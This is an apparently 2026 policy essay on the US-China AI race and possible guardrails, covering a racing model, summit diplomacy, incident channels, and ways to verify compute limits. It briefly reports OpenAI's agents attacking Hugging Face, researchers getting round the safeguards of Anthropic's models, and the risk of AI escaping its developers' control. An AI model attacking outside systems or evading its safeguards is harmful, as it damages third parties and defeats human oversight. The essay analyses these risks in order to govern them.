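These inputs are invented, but they show that someone who dreads a Chinese win can rationally accept a good deal of danger. The result depends heavily on *e*. If the disaster is human extinction, setting *e* at 0.5 means thinking that a Chinese win would be half as bad as everyone dying, and few people would say so on reflection. The calculation also assumes that both countries would be equally careful with what they built. If Chinese developers were more reckless, the case for racing would be stronger.

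People on both sides of the argument tend to assume that a Chinese lead would be terrible. Dario Amodei, who wants a slower pace, wrote in September that such a lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026) replied in *The Race to What?* that this was "more asserted than demonstrated", and asked which capabilities China would lead in, for how long, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too.

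### A model of the race

The risk from racing depends on how the rivals respond to each other, but the sum above treats it as a fixed number. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) analyzed this dependence in *Racing to the Precipice*, which researchers still cite in work on AI races, including *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

In the model, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is called enmity. An enmity of 0 means the team does not care who wins, and an enmity of 1 means it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

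Take two teams that know each other's capability, and let *d* be the leader's advantage in capability. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*. The follower then has two options:

- Overtake the leader, which is worth almost *s* − *d*, the chance that its own hurried AI works.
- Let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* − *se*.

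Overtaking is better when *d* is smaller than *se*, or equivalently when *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. To stay ahead, the leader must therefore keep *s* at or below *d*/*e*, and *s* can never exceed 1. If the leader takes more precautions than that, the follower cuts its own and wins. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula but write Δ for the lead.

| Lead *d* | Enmity *e* | Safety *s* | Risk of disaster |
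|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In the model, a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 give a risk of 0.6. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity cuts the risk to 0.2. The model therefore gives some support both to Trump's wish to stay ahead and to the case for better relations with China.

A lead and a level of safety are in the same units because a team can trade one for the other. If complete precautions would delay a developer by 15 months, a lead of 0.2 is three months, about the gap that Raschka measured in December. If better methods halved that delay, the same three months would count as a lead of 0.4, and the risk would again fall to 0.2. Research that shortens the delay is therefore as useful as a longer lead.

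A lead reduces risk only if the leader uses it to improve safety. A leader that doubled its lead but kept its safety at 0.4 would still face a risk of 0.6. In the model, the leader understands the danger and takes every precaution its lead allows. Trump, by contrast, claimed a long lead in September while arguing against a slowdown.

The enmity in the formula is also the follower's, because the follower decides whether to gamble. If the United States is ahead, the formula includes China's fear of an American win but not American fear of China. A policy that lengthens the lead may therefore make nobody safer if it also frightens China. In the example in the last row of the table, if chip controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised Chinese enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the risk would stay at 0.6.

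More competitors raise the risk, because the top two are then likely to be closer together. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 0.5, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Several American companies are racing each other as well as China, so Anthropic could not safely use a year's lead over Beijing to slow down if OpenAI were a month behind.

Knowing how capable each team is can increase the risk. With the same numbers, two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, face a risk of 50% instead of 67%. When teams can see that the gap is small, the leader has to cut its precautions to stay in front. Secrecy is an awkward remedy, though, because it makes trust harder to build.

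In the model, as in the argument, somebody always builds the AI and whoever is first takes the whole prize. The model also lets only the winner cause a disaster, although a careless team in second place might cause one too. Nobody can measure *e* or *s* for real countries, so the model is more useful for showing what raises or lowers the risk than for forecasting it.

### Winning a race for something nobody controls

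A country gains nothing from being first if its own AI escapes its control. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing makes this more likely because it leaves less time for research on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and makes it harder for the two countries to share what they learn. They compare the choice with the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red". In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that would be an enmity above 1, where a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's success, but they left this case out.

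In the best-known reply, from June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it to do extra safety work at the most dangerous moment, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Trump similarly claimed in September that winning the race would help to deal with the risks, but he did not say that the United States would slow down once it was far enough ahead.

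Aschenbrenner's plan is consistent with the race model, in which a leader also benefits from using up its lead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the plan would work in practice, because China might attack before the United States finished, and an American monopoly on superintelligence could help someone become a dictator at home. They also think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether such a system would have the right goals. That is a little harsh, since the 2025 AI Action Plan did call for research into why models behave as they do. But a plan to use up the lead later needs some sign that the time has come, and the administration has not named one.

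### Mallaby on adoption and three conflicting goals

Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, disputes the idea that the first country to build the best model wins. In the think tank's podcast *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* (2026), he says that a superb model is of limited use until companies, armies and government departments put it to work. To do that, they have to settle who is liable for mistakes and whether customers have agreed to the use of their data, and they need data centres and electricity. On a visit to China in March, he was struck by how much companies there cared about applications. For example, cameras and AI now inspect the underside of the Shanghai to Beijing bullet train, which mechanics used to crawl under to check.

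In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the host makes a related comparison, that nobody really won the electricity race. This is fair for most uses of AI, but electricity did not design better power stations, and AI may be able to improve AI. If AI speeds up AI research, a laboratory could use its model to pull further ahead without waiting for customers to adopt it, and METR's study suggests that Anthropic has begun to do so. Mallaby's argument is therefore good against the claim that a few months' lead decides who will be richer or stronger, but weaker against the claim that recursive self-improvement would let the leader stay ahead permanently.

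Mallaby is also less afraid of a strong China than most people in Washington. The United States is the only country to have used atom bombs in war, and it did so when no other country had them. He thinks that more equal AI powers might likewise deter each other. But deterrence requires each side to know roughly what the other has. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles, so both sides might go into a war expecting to win. Mallaby worries more that China will match a model like Mythos and release the weights, which would give every criminal group a copy even if the United States were still ahead.

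His "trilemma" is that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these goals partly conflict. For example, the country needs data centres to stay ahead, but voters dislike them. He also says the administration kept Anthropic's Mythos model from almost everyone, then allowed a wider release, then told the company to withdraw it, while leaving a similarly powerful OpenAI model alone. He thinks the government improvised because it had no rules ready.

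Trump's November answer touches on all three goals. He wants to stay ahead, he doesn't mind guardrails, and he is an "AI bull". The argument for accepting risk is based only on the first goal, so it leaves out the risk of a public backlash. Mallaby recalls that Chinese imports eliminated about two million American jobs over 12 years, a small share of the labour market, yet turned much of American politics against trade. If a frightened public blocked enough data centres, the United States could lose its lead even if it passed no safety laws. A guardrail that reassured voters might then help the United States stay ahead.

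### Does talk of a race create one?

China might race harder because Americans keep saying that it is racing. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors sell AI and would benefit from lighter rules. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares the alarm over DeepSeek's model in January 2025 with that over Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. Chuck Schumer, who led the Democrats in the Senate, told his colleagues that people were calling DeepSeek's model AI's "Sputnik moment".

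The gap between American and Chinese models is real and has recently been small, unlike the "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that American politicians warned of after Sputnik, which turned out not to exist. Chinese companies are also competing hard, however they describe it. Zhipu reportedly wants its next model to train itself, and it has reason to want this regardless of what American politicians say.

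Talk of a race probably matters more for the Chinese government than for Chinese companies. Companies compete for customers anyway, while the government decides whether to treat superintelligence as a matter of national survival. If Beijing believed that Washington was about to gain permanent dominance, it might spend heavily on its own programme and relax its rules, or even attack. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack is unlikely for now, because officials tend to regard superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons, but that it would become more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was improving itself very fast. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for such a crisis.

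In *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) argues that the United States and China should treat safety as a shared priority. Hyams sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI guardrails, so this is advocacy. But the race model supports the argument, because each speech about American dominance gives the country that is behind a reason to take more risks.

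### If China does not hold back

The obvious objection to restraint is that China might not do the same. Leavy (2026) called Amodei's proposal for a slower pace "a gift to China" in the title of an UnHerd article. Even Bauschard, who criticises the race argument, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

This objection matters in the race model. The most safety the leader can choose without letting the follower win is *d*/*e*, the lead divided by the enmity, but this formula assumes that the follower also fears a disaster. A follower that did not believe in the danger would take no precautions, and the leader could then choose safety of only *d* without losing. With a lead of 0.2, the risk would be 0.8 instead of 0.6, and reducing enmity would not help. Persuading China that the danger is real could therefore be worth more than staying ahead in the race, and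 a president who calls the danger a hoax is badly placed to do that.

The same logic applies between companies, which Sacks seems to overlook. In September he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. But a company that slows down alone gives the lead to a less careful one, just as Sacks fears the United States would give it to China. If every month counts in the race between countries, the same is true of the race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Unlike Sacks, Mallaby concludes from these facts that no company can make the race safer by leaving it, so only governments can slow it, and probably only the US and Chinese governments together.

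Light regulation has not stopped China from catching up. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Sacks used the July release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 to argue for a hands-off approach. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China was closing the gap, but not because America had too much regulation. Marcus has the stronger argument, because the United States had no federal law requiring safety tests, so such a law can't explain China's gains. Passing one might still help China catch up, but the chips, talent and copied answers that helped Moonshot would be available either way.

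Countries have options besides racing or giving up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that people who want to race overlook cooperation and carefully designed deterrence. If the aim is to prevent China from gaining a decisive advantage, an agreement that stopped both countries from gaining one would achieve it with less danger. They conclude that racing is in nobody's self-interest. That goes too far if the other side would cheat, but the case for racing is still incomplete, because its proponents compare the risks of racing only with a Chinese win and not with an agreement.

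*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The race model doesn't include the option of nobody building the AI, but its results suggest how a moratorium might come about. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leading country's expected value is 0.4 and the follower's is 0.2. If both countries valued the world without superintelligence at more than 0.4, both would do better to stop, even if neither cared about the other. But a leading country that believed the risk was only 0.2 would expect 0.8 from carrying on and might well refuse. A country led by someone who thinks the danger is "not nearly as real" as people say has less reason to agree to a moratorium, however well it gets on with its rival.

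## Can the United States and China adopt guardrails together?

Trump's condition concerns only the gap between the two countries, so a rule that binds both could be much stricter than a purely American one and still satisfy him. But China has to want the rule too, and each government has to be able to tell whether the other is cheating.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Their governments agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but have not yet published any limits.

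### Halts, slowdowns and ceilings

If the American lead is three months, as Raschka estimated, a six-month halt by the United States alone would more than erase it. If both countries halted for six months, the United States would still be three months ahead when work resumed.

A shared slowdown also preserves the gap, and China would need longer to close it. If both countries worked at half speed, Chinese developers would need six months to make the progress that now takes them three.

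A limit on model capability works differently because the United States would reach it first and stop, while China would continue until it reached the limit too.

| Rule | Only the United States adopts it | Both countries adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month halt | 3 months behind | 3 months ahead |
| Twelve-month halt | 9 months behind | 3 months ahead |
| Half speed for twelve months | 3 months behind | Ahead by the same amount of progress |
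| Permanent ceiling | Further behind every month | Level |

All the joint rules meet Trump's condition, since even a tie would not put the United States behind China. He would probably dislike the ceiling, though, because he wants the United States to be first.

China's interests are the opposite. A halt would keep it in second place, while a ceiling would let it catch up, so Beijing has the least reason to accept a halt, the joint rule that suits Trump best. Chinese leaders might still agree to one if they feared the technology enough or got something in return. For example, a halt in training would not stop chip factories, so China could use the time to narrow the American advantage in chips. China would also like looser export controls, but the United States kept those out of the talks in September.

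### From Beijing to Washington

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, before Trump returned to office. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi's summit in Beijing in May 2026 produced new channels for consultation, but it was uncertain whether these would prove useful, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. By mid-September, each country saw the other as the obstacle to a global safety strategy, according to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026).

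On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. China's commerce ministry later called the discussion the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

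Trade officials are a slightly odd choice to handle the danger of runaway AI. They meet often and can bargain with tariffs, but a dispute over soybeans could delay talks about safety.

Trump seemed to want very little from the summit. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as writing on 24 September that he and Xi would talk a good deal about super intelligence, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that China took the same view. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi then urged AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. Trump's description of the Chinese position was therefore incomplete at best.

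When the visit ended, the two governments announced an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Separately, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

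The White House's text on AI is almost the same as the Chinese version, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two. The next exchange would take place "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese version calls it AI throughout. That disagreement is harmless, but it suggests that the two governments may have trouble agreeing on a definition of "loss of control".

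None of this contradicted Trump's wish to leave things as they were, because talking about risks and reporting accidents do not stop anyone from building AI.

### An alert channel without a threshold

Some people compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone". But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and nobody has said whether the United States would have had to tell China about it.

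The most detailed public agenda for November came from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in November's AI dialogue?"). It proposed common grades of risk, so that both countries mean the same thing by a major danger or a serious loss of control. It also called for agreement on which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what should happen to a country that fails to report them. Someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to move on to specifics in November.

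According to the same account, Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, said that cooperation might be slow at the federal level and that California could go first. The US Constitution bars states from making treaties, but California could swap information about incidents. California law already requires developers to report serious ones.

Bessent gave the American account of the talks on 10 November, two days after CBS broadcast Trump's interview. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow down. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later neither government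 had publicly explained who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert.

A channel between the two governments needs staff who will answer it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined the call. Governments can also share only what they know. Anthropic did not discover a January break-in until August, and no federal law would have required it to tell the US government even then.

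### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, where they set out contrasting approaches to AI. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

Yet Trump told NBC the same day that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" and that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The article gives sums in yen and may be a translation, so his exact words are uncertain. It also reports that he opposes "strong regulations" meant to control and suppress super intelligence, and says he won't allow them.

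On 20 November Trump said he and Xi had agreed to pursue joint guardrails. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) reported only that the two men wanted to cooperate on safety rules. Either way, Trump's position had shifted in two months. He had wanted no change when he went to the September summit, but was publicly promoting one when he returned from Shenzhen.

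Bessent described a more definite result to CNBC that day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved" when AI makes military decisions of any kind. He said they had also agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

One of these rules covers every military decision, and the other covers only major actions. The word "involved" is also vague. An officer who approves hundreds of computer-chosen targets in a day is involved, but may not have examined any of them closely.

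Bessent also said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". That is true of a decision to start a war, which no sensible government wants to leave to software. But armies use AI in battle partly because it is faster than people, and a side that kept its officers involved in decisions might lose to one that did not. Human control of military AI is therefore a guardrail that is easier for the two countries to adopt together than alone.

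### What China put on the record

The official Chinese account of the meeting is much less detailed. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks, and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It reported that Trump called for more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence". *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces Xinhua's text, which contains no mention of guardrails or military AI.

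Official summaries leave a lot out, so Xinhua's silence doesn't show that Trump or Bessent invented anything. Xi's remark about human control is at least consistent with what Bessent described. But China published the agreed AI items after the September summit, and this time Xinhua reported an agreement to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship. Most likely, the leaders talked about AI and agreed in general terms, without writing down a rule.

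| Item | Best evidence for it | What nobody has defined |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments' September announcements | Its agenda and powers |
| Incident channel | Both governments' September announcements | Which incidents count, how soon to report them, who answers |
| Sharing of testing methods | Bessent's speech of 10 November | Which tests, and whether companies take part |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's interview of 20 November | "Involved" and "major" |
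| Joint guardrails | Trump's remarks of 19 and 20 November | Everything, including "minimum" |

Little seems to have happened since. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) wrote on 28 November that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. There is also little public evidence that the promised November round of the dialogue took place. On 24 November, the caption to a Caixin opinion piece still described it as due that month, and by early December neither government appeared to have published a result. The officials may have met without announcing it, or counted their discussions in Shenzhen as the November round.

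In the Caixin piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) wants the two countries to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Agreeing on that would give them a guardrail in the ordinary sense, a duty that companies could break. Trump and Xi should get another chance to talk in mid-December, when they expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

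### What would a real agreement contain?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but gave nobody the power to inspect laboratories, and the Soviet Union, which had signed it, secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years. To avoid a similar failure, an AI agreement would need a clearly defined limit, some way to check compliance, and a response to cheating.

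"AI must remain under human control" is a fine aim, but no inspector could check it. Computing power is easier, because training a frontier model takes a great many chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Biden's 2023 order used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for reporting a model. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and manages perhaps 40% of that in real training. A run at the threshold would therefore take

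10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

which is about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. With cooling they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as some 30,000 American homes.

Such a threshold goes out of date. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given model to a third every year, a model that needs 30,000 chips now would need 10,000 in a year and about 3,000 the year after. The negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would subject more ordinary businesses to it.

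### Checks that are possible now

Each country can already watch the other's largest data centres from space. Satellite images show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Epoch AI has used such images and public permits to estimate the size of American sites. The images don't show what the chips are doing, but they would make it hard to hide a new site of several hundred megawatts.

Governments could also exchange lists of chips and let inspectors count them. Software can help establish where a chip is. In 2025 Nvidia developed an optional version that works by timing a chip's reply to a message from a server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip with a round-trip time of 10 milliseconds or less can't be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. A cheater can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it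 seem nearer.

China may not welcome this. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking features and "backdoors" in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. For both sides to trust a system, Chinese engineers would probably need to be able to examine its hardware and code, as would American engineers if China supplied any of it.

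Once inspectors know where the chips are, they needn't examine all of them. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to account for what they found. If a fraction *f* of the chips took part in a forbidden run, a sample of *n* would include at least one of them with probability

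1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the chips in a data centre are being used to cheat, inspectors who check a random sample of 300 will find at least one of them about 95% of the time, even if there are 100,000 chips in total. They could take such a sample today, but chips don't yet keep tamper-proof fingerprints.

Shared incident reports and joint tests need no new technology. Each government could run an agreed set of tests on its own companies' models and send the other the results, leaving out details that would show someone how to build a weapon. A government could fake its results, but if a model is open-weight, the other side could download it and repeat the tests. Most of China's best models are open-weight.

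### Checks that are not ready

The hardest technical problem is learning what a chip is computing without learning the owner's secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to oversee work done on thousands of advanced chips. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually use these methods to verify rules on large-scale AI, even if one method failed. But some of the technology doesn't exist yet, and some of the rest hasn't been tested against a determined adversary.

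*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) is also fairly optimistic, arguing that many agreements could be verified without speculative advances. But a working system could still take a long time to establish. Arms control negotiators took decades to get from satellite photographs to inspectors inside missile factories.

Hidden chips would remain a problem even with perfect monitoring of known ones. American officials can trace many of Nvidia's sales, but smugglers have moved chips into China, and only China knows exactly how many Huawei makes. Inspectors would need access to chip factories as well as data centres.

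Automated AI research worries the 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and it may be the hardest thing to limit because governments are least able to check it. A company that uses AI agents to improve its next model is running a finished model, much as it does when it serves customers, so the two kinds of work could look alike from outside. To tell them apart, an inspector might have to see the agents' instructions or results, which companies especially want to keep secret. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence about Anthropic's research because competitors might use it, and it would be very unlikely to show the same material to Chinese officials.

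### How quickly would the cheat have to be caught?

Verification does not have to be perfect to meet Trump's condition. Suppose both countries halt, but China secretly continues at a fraction *s* of its normal pace. If the United States needs *D* months to find out and restart its own work, it loses

*s* × *D* months

of its lead. A secret project would probably run below full speed, because it would have to hide its chips and staff. At half speed, a cheat would need six months to use up a three-month American lead, and 18 months to put the United States six months behind. At full speed the times are three and nine months. By this reckoning, inspectors who took a year to expose a half-speed cheat would leave the United States only three months behind, which is second place but not a deep one.

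Recursive self-improvement would make this result less reassuring. If AI doubled the secret project's normal pace, the project would need only four and a half months to put the United States six months behind, and its pace might increase further. A deal is therefore easier to police before automated research accelerates AI progress than afterwards.

China has less room for error than the United States because it is already behind, and any American cheating would leave it further behind. It already has to guess how good the private models in American laboratories are. The United States would have to open those laboratories to inspectors that China trusts. No American official is known to have offered this, and some companies would fight it.

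If one country cheats during a halt, the obvious response is for the other to resume work. That threat is credible only if the other country has kept its chips and researchers ready, which makes a long halt expensive. For a violation that didn't justify ending the whole agreement, either government could instead suspend their trade truce, which lasts until 10 January 2027, or their plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of imports from each side.

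One reason for caution is that Xi promised President Barack Obama in 2015 that China would not hack companies to steal commercial secrets, and American officials later accused China of breaking the promise. But that agreement had no inspections, and counting data centres should be easier than proving hacking, which a government can easily deny.

### Paris and the United Nations

Other countries have tried to agree on AI guardrails without waiting for Trump and Xi. On 9 November, the day after the CBS broadcast, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or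 common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The Paris Call would hardly have threatened the American lead. Its alerts resemble those Trump had already accepted with China, and OpenAI and Anthropic evidently thought they could accept the testing. Trump may object to who else is involved rather than to what the Call contains. The United States also refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which China signed.

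On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Trump had rejected something close to independent oversight at the UN in September, calling it a "globalist scheme". The process would also be slow, since nearly 200 governments would struggle to agree within a year, and AI can change a lot in that time.

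China prefers a wider forum, while Trump prefers to deal with Xi directly. Yuyuan Tantian wanted the November dialogue to be open to more countries, and in 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Trump's approach makes some sense for frontier models, because nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese, and two governments can negotiate faster than a larger group. But a company that could not train a model at home might rent chips in data centres in Malaysia or the Gulf, so a bilateral deal would also need help from the countries that host those data centres.

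## Which US rules could meet Trump's condition?

An agreement with China would take time to negotiate and longer to verify, so the first rules to test Trump's condition will probably be American. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from 3 January 2027, with about 255 of the 435 seats in the House and 54 of the 100 in the Senate after their midterm gains. They would need about six Republican senators to get most bills through the Senate, because it takes 60 votes to end a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a vote. Trump could then veto the bills, and an override takes two thirds of each house. With every member voting, Democrats would need about 35 Republicans in the House and 13 in the Senate to override him.

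Trump therefore decides, in negotiation, whether a bill meets his condition. Democrats could try to avoid a veto by attaching AI rules to a bill he needs, since he can't veto only part of a bill. In his first term, Congress overrode only one of his ten vetoes, on the annual defence policy bill.

The outgoing Congress could still act in its last weeks. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that some Democrats feared Republicans would use that time to push through an AI bill of their choosing. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that hasn't passed by January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

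### What Trump can do without Congress

A president can direct federal agencies and use powers that Congress has already granted. Trump did both in June 2026 through his executive order on AI security, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run power grids. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval.

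Trump had postponed this order in May, citing the American lead. He rejected the earlier draft hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). That draft called for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). On Raschka's estimate, a 90-day wait would have used up nearly all of the American lead. The change from 90 days to 30 is the best evidence so far of how long a delay Trump will accept, although both versions were voluntary.

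It is hard to tell how much testing has followed. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), officials finished the framework by their August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still secret. The government also has older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that give its standards agency access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements don't cover every frontier company or require anyone to publish the results.

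Federal testing is voluntary and mostly secret, and the new part concerns hacking. A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon might never count as "covered". The Congressional Research Service also warned that a developer could decline to take part, and that 30 days might be too short to find the problems.

The administration has been much tougher on Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways round the models' safeguards, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). American export law lets the department impose such a requirement by letter, without first consulting the public. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking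 capabilities.

This was a severe limit on release, applied to a leading American developer in the same month that Trump's order disclaimed any licensing. Trump evidently does not think such limits always threaten the US lead, at least when his own officials impose them. A company might well prefer a law, because it would then at least know in advance what it had to prove and how long a decision would take.

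### What the White House has done since the interview

Trump's main instrument is now the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it until 12 February 2027 (120 days) to settle how the government should handle AI. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and one of them, Emil Michael, is building a system for companies to report break-ins, jailbreaks and other problems. But the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

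On 3 December, almost four weeks after the interview, the White House published deadlines for the voluntary accord that Trump had signed with AI companies in September, which had no dates. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed that by 31 December they will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

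These are the most specific guardrails that Trump's administration has attached to his name since he told Douthat that he didn't mind them. They are also easy to meet, because a company can hire an auditor in an afternoon. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. METR's team spent about three months studying Anthropic's research. Audits of similar depth that started in January would not produce results until April, and the companies may have released another generation of models by then.

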